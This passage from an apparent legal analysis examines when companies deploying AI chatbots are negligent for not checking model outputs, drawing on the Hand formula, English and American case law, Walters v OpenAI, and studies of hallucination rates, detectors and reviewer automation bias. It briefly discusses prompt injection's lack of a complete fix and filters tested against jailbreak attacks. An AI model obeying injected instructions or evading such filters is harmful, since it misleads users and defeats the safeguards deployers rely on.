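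The FTC's case against Rite Aid is a better precedent for output checking than the SQL injection cases, because the FTC objected to the company's failure to measure how often its AI was wrong. The harm to customers was also more serious than a lost discount, so testing would have been easier to justify. However, Rite Aid's system did not generate text, and the case never went to trial.

### Where a complete fix exists

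The main objection to using SQL injection as a precedent is that programmers know how to fix it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that the comparison can mislead even experienced engineers. A database can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model has no such boundary because it only predicts the next piece of text. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and David C advises readers to be wary of products that claim to stop it.

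He is writing about what goes into a model. Whether the output side has a complete fix depends on what the company does with the text:

- If a web page displays the text, encoding it is as dependable as a parameterised query.
- If the text is a command to cancel a booking, an ownership check would have saved the stranger's seat, but it would not stop the assistant from cancelling the wrong one of a customer's own two bookings.
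- If the text is a refund rule that a customer will read, no check of free text is sure to catch every false answer.

The SQL injection cases therefore strongly support the customer whose login an attacker stole, and give good support to the stranger. In both situations, the company could have blocked the harm with ordinary code, whatever the model wrote. David C recommends such safeguards, which limit what the system can do instead of trying to keep every malicious instruction away from the model.

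These cases help the customer with the $800 ticket much less. Her lawyer could argue only that some precaution would have made the error less likely, not that a simple defence would have prevented it. The law does not require a precaution to be perfect, and the tug owner was at fault for not having radios even though they could not have stopped the storm. But the FTC and the ICO never had to decide how much imperfect protection was enough, because the companies they penalised had left out defences that worked.

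She could also cite David C, who writes that a system that cannot tolerate the risk remaining after every safeguard may not be a good use for a language model. She could argue that the company should not have let a model write refund rules at all, when the assistant could have displayed the published page. That precaution would cost little and remove the risk, at least for questions the page answers. The company would reply that customers ask about situations the page does not cover, and that an assistant that only displays pages is little better than a search box.

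The history of SQL injection also weakens the defence that other companies do not check their outputs either. David C dates the peak of these attacks to around 2010, when few database-backed websites had dealt with the risk. The FTC had been calling the failure to address it unreasonable since 2003, without waiting for the industry to adopt the defences.

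## How much checking is reasonable

In the claim over the $800 ticket, a court would have to decide how much imperfect checking the travel company should have paid for. Judges weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The best-known statement of that test comes from a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor with nobody aboard to notice the leak.

### The absent bargee

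On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was tied up at a Manhattan pier, carrying flour. Two men working from a tug checked its ropes carelessly while moving other barges, and it drifted off with five barges tied to it. A tanker's propeller broke a hole in its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the employee who looked after the barge, had left the evening before.

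In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge's owner shared the blame for its sinking. He reviewed a century of cases on unattended barges and found no general rule. He explained that there could not be one, because the care an owner must take depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L, which economists call the expected loss.

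Hand noted that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away, and he left open what care required at night. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

A bargee aboard the *Anna C* could not have stopped it from drifting, because the men from the tug would have ignored him, but he could have found the leak in time to call for help. Similarly, checking outputs doesn't make a model less likely to invent a refund rule, but it may catch the rule before a customer pays for a ticket.

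English judges weigh similar factors without using a formula. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not negligent towards a woman hit by a ball in the street, because batsmen had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), it held that a council should have given goggles to a garage worker who was blind in one eye, even if it did not have to give them to his colleagues, because losing his other eye would leave him completely blind. Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 also lets a court consider whether requiring a precaution might discourage a desirable activity.

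### One precaution at a time

The formula applies to each precaution that the claimant says the defendant left out, so asking whether "checking" as a whole is worth its cost misuses it. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025), a handout for law students, describes a railway whose trains have a 50 percent chance each year of starting a crop fire that costs $200,000. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Electrifying the line would prevent every fire but cost $200,000 a year, so the railway is not negligent for keeping its steam engines. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 and cut the chance of a fire to 30 percent. They would lower the expected loss by $40,000, so a railway without them is negligent.

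The same reasoning works for the travel company's assistant. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant handles one million conversations a year, 0.5 percent of them contain a false statement about money, and 2 percent of those statements lead a customer to lose $400. That makes 5,000 false statements and 100 customers who lose money, with an expected loss of $40,000 a year.

Software that compares each answer with the company's refund page costs $0.002 per conversation, or $2,000 a year. If it catches 80 percent of the false statements, it saves customers $32,000, so a company that leaves it out looks careless.

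Now suppose the software also refers the 1 percent of conversations it cannot judge to an employee, who reads them for $1 each. The review costs $10,000 a year. If it catches a further 10 percent of the original false statements, it saves only $4,000, so the company is not negligent if it skips the review.

A claimant's lawyer could disguise this result by presenting the software and the employee as a package that costs $12,000 and saves $36,000. The package passes the test only because the software's net saving of $30,000 outweighs the employee's net cost of $6,000.

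Precautions sometimes need to be assessed together. In another of Pandya's examples, spark arresters cost $50,000 and save $40,000, while a water tank costs $15,000 and saves $12,500, so neither is worth buying alone. Together they cost $65,000 and save $89,500 because each makes the other more effective. Output checks can depend on each other in the same way. Software that only flags doubtful answers prevents no losses if nobody reads the flags, and without flags an employee would have to search a million conversations. If the travel company's software could flag answers but not block them, a court should assess the software and the employee together.

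### Advice about medicines

More serious harm can reverse these results. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant with the same error rates, but each harmful false statement causes an injury valued at $50,000. The expected loss rises to $5 million.

| Precaution, added in this order | Yearly cost | Saved, refund assistant | Saved, medicines assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software compares every answer with a trusted source | $2,000 | $32,000 | $4,000,000 |
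| Employee reads the 1 percent that the software refers | $10,000 | $4,000 | $500,000 |
| Employees read every conversation and catch 70 percent of what is left | $1,000,000 | $2,800 | $350,000 |

The pharmacy would be negligent if it refused to pay an employee $10,000 to prevent $500,000 of injuries. But it would not have to pay $1 million for staff to read every conversation, because the cheaper checks would already prevent 90 percent of the harm.

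The order in which the checks are compared matters a good deal. If the pharmacy had no checks, staff who caught 70 percent of the false statements would save $3.5 million at a cost of $1 million, and a lawyer could present full human review as an obvious duty. The claimant would have a better argument that the pharmacy should have installed the software, which would have saved more at a five-hundredth of the cost.

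Whether full review passes the test also depends on the cost of each injury. Reading every conversation would prevent seven injuries a year at about $143,000 each. A wrong dose can kill, so a typical injury could cost more than that, in which case full review would pass.

The pharmacy might also have staff review only the riskiest conversations. Suppose that 1 percent of conversations are about blood thinners, and that they account for half of the harm that remains after the two cheaper checks. Staff could read those 10,000 conversations for $10,000 and prevent $175,000 of injuries. A claimant injured by bad advice on a blood thinner should therefore argue for review of only those conversations, not all 1 million.

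Some critics object to adding up costs and losses in this way. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a California Law Review article, begins with the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel system could explode in a crash. Ford argued that a safety feature costing $11 per car would cost $137 million in total and prevent only $49.5 million of harm, but the jury found against it. By contrast, Maria Calles persuaded the Illinois Supreme Court that a jury could find the maker of Scripto lighters negligent for not childproofing them. She showed that childproofing would cost $50 million in total and prevent at least $200 million of harm. She also showed that each buyer would pay only a few cents more, while families with children faced a far larger expected loss.

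The article proposes that courts first compare the person who would bear the largest share of the cost with the person who faces the largest risk, and look at the totals only if the two stakes are roughly equal. If the pharmacy passed on the cost of full review, each customer would pay $1 per conversation. A customer asking about blood thinners would gain $17.50 in avoided harm, so a court following this approach might require full review even though the total cost exceeds the total benefit. Reviewing only conversations on dangerous subjects would avoid this conflict. Courts have not adopted the proposal, but a deployer should be wary of showing a jury a spreadsheet that puts a total dollar value on injuries.

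Pandya notes that judges do not typically include the Hand formula in jury instructions, and that Hand warned in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that its factors are hard to estimate precisely. The formula works better as a guide to the evidence and arguments each side needs.

### False alarms and slower answers

The price of the software is only part of B. In one of Pandya's variations, the railway makes a profit of $350,000 a year from enthusiasts who want to ride behind a steam engine. Electrification would cost $35,000 to install and run, but it would eliminate 60 percent of that profit, so its total cost is $245,000. Similarly, if an employee had to approve each reply before the customer saw it, the travel company would lose the instant answers that made the assistant worth having.

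False alarms can be just as expensive. Suppose the travel company's software wrongly blocks 1 percent of correct answers, and each blocked customer makes a call that costs the company $5. These roughly 10,000 calls would cost $50,000 a year, more than the $32,000 the software saves. The company could then defend its decision not to install the software. But that defence would fail if the software could show the refund page whenever it blocked an answer, because most customers would then have no reason to call.

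For the pharmacy, a false alarm might block a correct overdose warning. Perry (2024) notes that precautions can themselves harm other people. For example, a news site that leaves out unconfirmed details about alleged swindlers is less likely to defame an innocent person but leaves future victims less protected. Perry finds very few signs that judges are willing to count such harms. A deployer with evidence that its filter blocks useful safety information would have a sound argument but little case law to support it.

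### How often assistants give false answers

Published error rates are much higher than the 0.5 percent in the example, though they measure something different. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists evaluate more than 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue and a fifth had major accuracy issues, such as invented or outdated information. Media organisations in 18 countries took part, and the German broadcaster DW reports that they put common news questions to four assistants. They used the same method as a BBC study from February 2025, which had found significant issues in more than half of the answers it checked.

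AI tools seem to do no better on financial questions. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57 percent of cases. In 2026, the British consumer group Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five AI tools and gave them accuracy marks of between 58 and 67 percent. These marks grade the quality of answers, so a mark of 58 percent does not mean that 42 percent of answers were false. But some answers were wrong. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist, and Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said that its own tests with search switched on gave different results.

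In a separate test, Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit on these tax-free savings was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake. Customers often ask questions that contain a false assumption, such as "how do I claim the discount after my trip?", so a company should include such questions in its tests.

A travel assistant that answers from a single refund page has an easier job than a general chatbot asked about pensions or the war in Ukraine, so it should make fewer mistakes. A court could not simply apply the EBU's figures to it, but a claimant could use them to question a deployer who assumes an error rate of 0.5 percent without measuring it. The error rate also affects what the company must do. If the other invented figures stay the same, paying an employee $10,000 to read referred conversations becomes worthwhile once more than 1.25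 percent of conversations contain a false statement.

Only the deployer has the logs needed to measure its own error rate, though the claimant can demand them in discovery. If the deployer has never sampled its conversations, it will have no figure of its own to answer an expert who relies on the public studies.

### What automatic checks catch

The invented price of $0.002 is plausible. Amazon sells deployers a check that compares an answer with a source document, and at the end of 2024 its list price was 10 cents per thousand blocks of up to 1,000 characters. At that price, comparing an answer with a refund page of 10,000 characters costs about a tenth of a cent. Amazon has advertised that the check filters out more than 75 percent of hallucinated answers (those containing invented content) when the model works from supplied documents. This is the vendor's own figure, and Amazon did not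 give a false-alarm rate with it.

For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu and colleagues collected nearly 18,000 answers that language models had written from source documents, and had people mark the unsupported passages. A detector trained on this material caught about 81 percent of the answers with unsupported content, and about 77 percent of the answers it flagged did contain some. When the researchers just asked GPT-4 to find the errors, it caught nearly all of the bad answers, but more than half of its alarms were false. Newer models probably do better, but each deployer still has to choose between missing more errors and blocking more good answers.

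The choice is harder when errors are rare. About a third of the answers in the researchers' test set contained unsupported content, compared with one conversation in 200 at the travel company. If the company's software caught 80 percent of the false statements and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the sound conversations, it would raise about 4,000 justified alarms and 50,000 false ones. A detector that does very well in the laboratory may therefore be unreasonable to install in a call centre, unless the company can respond to its alarms cheaply.

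Filters perform better when someone can define the forbidden content in advance. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested filters on a model's inputs and outputs against 10,000 machine-written attacks designed to extract dangerous information, chiefly about chemical weapons. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the filters took almost 24 percent more computing power. A pharmacy could use this kind of filter to stop its assistant from recommending any dose, which is easier than judging whether a particular dose is correct.

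### What human reviewers catch

The example assumes that employees who read every conversation will catch 70 percent of the remaining errors. Experiments suggest that this figure may be too high because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason to doubt it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

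Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Half saw ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 percent on average, compared with about 85 percent for doctors who saw recommendations without errors. The experiment was small, and written cases lack the pressure and extra information of a real clinic.

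People also tend to overlook rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. After the two cheaper checks, only about one conversation in 2,000 at the pharmacy would still contain a false statement, so employees who read hundreds of correct answers a day would probably miss many of the few wrong ones.

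Time also limits checking. At $20 an hour, $1 pays for three minutes of an employee's work, which is enough to read a short conversation but hardly enough to look up how two drugs interact.

A deployer can use these results in court to argue that full human review would have prevented less harm than the claimant supposes, and therefore was not required. A claimant can use the same results against a deployer whose only precaution was an employee clicking "approve". The deployer would have a stronger defense if it had regularly put known errors in the review queue and recorded how many its reviewers found.

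### Walters v. OpenAI

The leading American ruling on negligence and a chatbot's false statement went against the claimant, the radio host Mark Walters, largely because he offered no evidence of this kind. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. When he then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not open links, but after he persisted it produced a summary saying that the complaint accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl already had the real complaint, found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and never published the accusation.

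Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, deciding the case without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, sets out the three independent grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as a statement of fact, Walters had not shown fault, and Walters, who had conceded that he suffered no harm, had no damages to recover.

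On fault, OpenAI had relied on an expert, Jules White, whose evidence Walters did not try to rebut. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) summarises White's view that a developer could not feasibly monitor the factual accuracy of a model's answers in real time, and that trying to do so would undercut the benefit of getting new text in seconds. OpenAI added that people could not feasibly review every answer before users saw it. In terms of the Hand formula, OpenAI was arguing that the burden of checking was either impossible to meet or as great as the value of the product.

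Walters had no competing evidence. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) reports that Judge Cason found he had not identified the procedures that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* quotes his lawyer's argument that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer could not operate a language model, however careful it was, without being liable for every mistake.

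She was right on this point. Walters had shown that errors were likely, which is evidence of P, but the only precaution he proposed was to keep ChatGPT off the market. He could have proposed a much less burdensome one. The version that Riehl used had no internet connection, so it could never summarise a web page from its address alone. A few lines of code could have recognised many such requests and returned a fixed refusal. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it left that out, and its expert's evidence that checking facts in general is difficult would have helped little.

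Cason also found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care. She cited its "industry-leading efforts" to reduce hallucinations and its "robust and recurrent warnings" to users, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

Warnings cost almost nothing, so nearly every deployer should give them, but their benefit depends on whether people act on them. Riehl was an unusually well-informed user who had seen ChatGPT invent things before. The customer with the $800 ticket had no such experience, and the company's own website gave her little reason to doubt the assistant. Tedone asks whether, as people come to trust AI more, courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight. A warning on the screen also does not directly help people who never see it, such as Walters or the stranger whose seat the assistant cancelled.

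The ruling is limited in other ways. It comes from a state trial court and does not bind other judges. Because Walters was a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, so he would have lost even if OpenAI had been careless. And the evidence on feasibility was about a general-purpose chatbot, which may be asked about any subject. The travel company's assistant answers questions about the company's own rules, and the company can check the answers against its refund page.

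### A standard set by the leading firm

Goldman thinks that Walters should never have sued, but he is uneasy about how the judge measured care. His *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* argues that OpenAI "essentially sets its own industry standard" because it is the dominant firm, so it will probably always meet the standard, while smaller companies without its resources may struggle. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) views the ruling more favourably because it gives developers a reason to warn users and work on reducing errors.

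Goldman's objection is strongest in defamation cases in states like Georgia. OpenAI's brief cites Georgia authority that the standard of care in a defamation case is "to a substantial degree, set by the profession itself". In an ordinary negligence case, such as a claim over a wrong dose, industry practice is only evidence of reasonable care, as Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper*. Even if the pharmacy had better software than all its competitors, it would be negligent under the Hand formula if it refused to pay $10,000 for a review that would prevent $500,000 of injuries.

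The formula also gives small companies some protection. Suppose a travel agency's assistant handles only 10,000 conversations a year, with the same error rates as the large company's. One customer a year would lose $400, so the agency would not have to spend $2,000 to set up a check. A small pharmacy with the same traffic would face an expected loss of $50,000, so its size would not excuse a failure to check.

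Goldman adds that references to industry standards lead to expensive arguments over what the industry is and whether the defendant should have adopted newer methods. The travel company would want the court to compare it with other travel companies, few of which employ AI researchers. The customer's lawyer would prefer a comparison with the firms that sell such assistants and the checks for them, because their catalogues show that the precaution was available and what it cost.

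## Professionals who rely on unchecked output

A deployer's duty to check model output is closest to settled in claims against professionals. A law firm that drafts with a chatbot, for example, is a deployer. Courts compare professionals with competent members of the same profession, so nobody would need to argue about which industry a solicitor belonged to. Several professions have also told their members in writing to check what a model produces.

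### Bolam and Bolitho

In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital without a relaxant drug and with little physical restraint, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors then disagreed about whether using relaxants or restraint was wise. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if others would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital, and English judges now apply the test to other professions too.

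The House of Lords limited the test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a two-year-old who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him. It held that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis, so they must have weighed the risks against the benefits. The judges expected to reject expert opinion only rarely, and did not reject it in that case. An earlier appeal from Hong Kong, *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), shows when a court might. The solicitors had followed the local custom of paying for a property in return for a promise of the documents, and the solicitor on the other side ran off with the money. The Privy Council held them negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

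American courts generally judge professionals by the custom of their field, the standard that Choi would extend to AI developers. The claimant usually needs an expert from the same field to prove what the custom is, and courts seldom overrule it. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held two eye specialists negligent for not giving a patient a cheap, harmless glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people of her age.

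Under either country's rule, a professional who passed on unchecked output would want a colleague to testify that competent practitioners do the same, but a lawyer in that position would struggle to find one.

### Lawyers and invented cases

The leading English authority is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases involving false citations. In the first, a barrister seeking temporary housing for a client cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim against two banks filed research that his client had done, partly with AI tools. Eighteen of its 45 citations were to cases that did not exist, and one invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

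The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies when they rely on research that someone else did with AI, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The judges noted that the risks were well known and that the Bar Council had told barristers in January 2024 to verify what these tools produce. They also doubted a tribunal's advice that users could reduce the risk by telling the tool not to answer when unsure. A court might be equally sceptical of a company whose only safeguard is an instruction telling its chatbot not to guess.

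In the United States, the American Bar Association similarly advised in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that a lawyer who relies on a model's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Breaking a professional conduct rule is not negligence in itself, but under the Association's model rules it may be evidence of a breach of the standard of care.

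Many people have ignored the advice. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about invented citations and similar material, which had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In the UK, a separate tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

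A fake citation is unusually easy to catch because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Hicks explains that other mistakes take more work to find. Someone has to read a real case to know whether it supports the argument. Checking whether a later court overturned it requires a citator, a database that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. Only a lawyer who knows the client will notice that a polished draft concedes a point that should have been contested. As models stop inventing cases, the remaining errors will be the hardest to find, and checking that a case exists, which would have saved the lawyers in *Ayinde*, will no longer be enough.

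### Sanctions and damages

Few of these decisions address negligence as a civil claim. A court that sanctions a lawyer is protecting its own process and the other side, who had to search for the missing cases. The database also includes warnings. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000.

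An English judge can make a wasted costs order if a lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused someone unnecessary expense. In the housing case, Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. He thought it would have been negligent to use AI text without checking it. But the barrister denied using AI and he could not decide whether she had, so his remark is not a ruling on unchecked output. "Negligent" also has a looser meaning for these orders. The Court of Appeal held in *Ridehalgh v Horsefield* (1994) that it covers any failure to show the competence expected of ordinary members of the profession, whether or not the lawyer breached a duty to the client.

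No reported judgment in either country appears to award a client damages because a lawyer relied on unchecked AI output. This is probably because the client must prove a loss. In the housing case, the council had housed the client before the judge considered the false citations. A Michigan patient who was suing a hospital may have a better grievance. Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney’s AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026) reports that her lawyer cited invented precedents and failed to win her a new trial. The appeals court ordered him to pay damages and expenses as a sanction, but a malpractice claim would depend on whether genuine precedents would have won her a new trial.

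Large sums in news reports can overstate the penalties for unchecked output. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. She owes more than $647,000 in judgments, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), but most of that is for other misconduct.

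### What surveyors must record

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the professional body for surveyors and property valuers, has been more specific about what a check involves. Its standard *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025) has bound its members since 9 March 2026. If an AI output materially affects a surveying service, a member must use professional judgement to assess its reliability and record the decision in writing, including the assumptions made and any concerns. A qualified, named surveyor must accept responsibility for using the output. Where a firm produces outputs automatically in large numbers, RICS asks for regular checks of random samples.

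RICS can discipline members who ignore the standard, and expects judges to take its standards into account. A valuer who relied on a model and kept no record would struggle to find a responsible body of surveyors to defend the omission, since RICS forbids it. The sampling requirement could also suit a company that runs a customer chatbot, although RICS does not say how large the samples must be.

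### Choosing, testing and refusing a tool

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement covers professionals in general. According to Whittaker, the Taskforce thinks a professional could be negligent for faults such as using an unsuitable model, failing to conduct due diligence, or failing to test or validate outputs effectively. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* adds that due diligence matters most when a system is new or its provider is untested. It also says that professionals should make sure someone has tested the system for the task, and should be able to explain to clients, at least broadly, how it works.

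The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists failing to test the AI and failing to validate its output as separate likely allegations. A solicitor may have chosen a research tool after careful trials and still be negligent for filing one of its drafts unread.

The Taskforce also thinks that failing to use AI can be negligent. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out its three examples:

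- A radiologist does not use a very effective and reasonably priced system for finding tumours.
- An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, which people could not review one by one.
- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a large volume of documents.

In the auditor's case, the AI system does the checking. A deployer that says its staff could never read a million conversations may face the same argument, because software could have read them.

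### Doctors who follow or overrule a model

A doctor may be liable for trusting a model or for ignoring it. In England, *Bolam* and *Bolitho* govern both decisions. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that when a clinician reasonably relies on a tool whose output is wrong, the defence will argue that the clinician breached no duty, and the patient may have to pursue the supplier. Unlike a lawyer, who can look up a citation, a radiologist has no database to check whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. She can only look again, and the tool may be better at this than she is.

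American juries may be more likely to find against doctors who overrule a correct AI warning. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In a version about a brain bleed, 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73 percent did. In a version about lung cancer, the figures were 65, 64 and 79 percent, in the same order.

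The participants read short written descriptions and did not deliberate, so real verdicts could differ. They also knew that the AI had been right, whereas a radiologist on a busy shift has to dismiss many false alarms. Still, a patient's lawyer will want to see what the system reported. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion, and such a note would help to show that the doctor did more than that.

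### A hospital's triage assistant

Suppose an English hospital installs a triage assistant in its emergency department. The assistant asks patients about their symptoms and decides who needs to see a doctor, and no nurse reads its decisions. A woman reports nausea and jaw pain, which can be signs of a heart attack. The assistant tells her to see her family doctor next week, and she collapses that night.

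The hospital cannot avoid liability simply because no clinician gave the advice. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that that hospital's duty covered what its receptionist told patients, and judged her by the standard of a competent person in that job. By analogy, a court could judge the triage assistant's advice by the standard of a competent triage nurse. The hospital also owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate to a supplier.

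The patient could also challenge the decision to let the assistant work alone, and then *Bolam* would apply. The hospital would call doctors to testify that a responsible department might do this. Under *Bolitho*, the judge would ask whether those doctors had weighed the risk, which they could hardly have done without knowing how often the assistant and nurses each miss emergencies. If a good trial had shown that the assistant missed fewer emergencies than nurses, leaving it unsupervised might be defensible. A hospital that had never measured the assistant's errors would probably lose on this point.

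An American patient could use similar evidence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a student lost a leg because of a badly managed plaster cast, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that the jury could consider state licensing rules, accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws.

### A retailer's chatbot

Suppose a hardware retailer runs a chatbot on its website. A customer who has poured bleach into a blocked sink asks whether she can add an acidic drain cleaner. The chatbot says yes, and the resulting chlorine gas injures her lungs. No chemist or plumber was involved in the answer. According to Legal Futures, no English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf. For a physical injury, though, she can rely on the ordinary duty not to endanger customers. It is harder to decide what standard of care to apply.

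In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an infection after a department store arranged for a jeweller to pierce her ears. The judge held that the jeweller only had to take the care expected of a reasonable jeweller, not a surgeon. Similarly, a court would compare the retailer with a reasonable shop that gives safety advice about its own products.

The Bar Council and RICS have told their members to verify AI output, but the retailer has no professional body, and no institution has told shops to verify what their chatbots say. The customer would therefore have to build the standard from sources such as OWASP's entry on misinformation and NIST's advice on testing. But the retailer also lacks the protection of *Bolam*, so it cannot win merely by calling as witnesses other retailers who leave their chatbots unchecked.

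The court in *Ayinde* was strict partly because judges have to trust what lawyers tell them, and that reason does not apply to a shop. A lawyer who files invented cases can also lose the right to practise, but the retailer does not need a licence to answer questions about drain cleaner.

Finally, the retailer has given no undertaking to the customer. A solicitor agrees to use professional skill for a particular client, usually for a fee, while the chatbot answers anyone for free. But if the retailer marketed the chatbot as a "home safety expert", the customer could argue that the retailer had claimed a special skill and should meet the standard of people who have it.

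The reasoning in *Ayinde* would still help her. The court required a check because the tools were known to be unreliable and an authoritative source was easy to consult. The retailer already has such a source in the drain cleaner's label, which warns against mixing the product with bleach. If she had asked which paint would last longest in a damp bathroom, there might be no comparable source, and the analogy with lawyers would be much weaker.

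The pharmacy chain with the medicines assistant falls between the hospital and the hardware shop. In Great Britain, a pharmacy must register with the General Pharmaceutical Council and have a responsible pharmacist in charge. A customer who took the wrong dose could therefore argue that the chain should have checked what a competent pharmacist would have checked, even if she never spoke to one.

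## Causation and the division of fault between developer, deployer and user

A customer who took the wrong dose has to prove that the pharmacy chain should have checked its AI assistant's answers and that the check would have kept the wrong dose from her. Lawyers call the second requirement the but-for test, because she must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness.

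A deployer that failed to check a model's answer can defend itself by arguing that the check would have missed the error anyway. This defence relies on the but-for test, which English law students usually learn from a 1966 case about three night-watchmen who went to hospital vomiting after drinking tea laced with arsenic. The doctor on duty refused to examine them and sent them home, and one of them, Mr Barnett, died later that day. *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (Wiss-Carline, 2026) explains that his widow lost her claim because even proper treatment would not have saved him.

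### Would the check have caught this answer?

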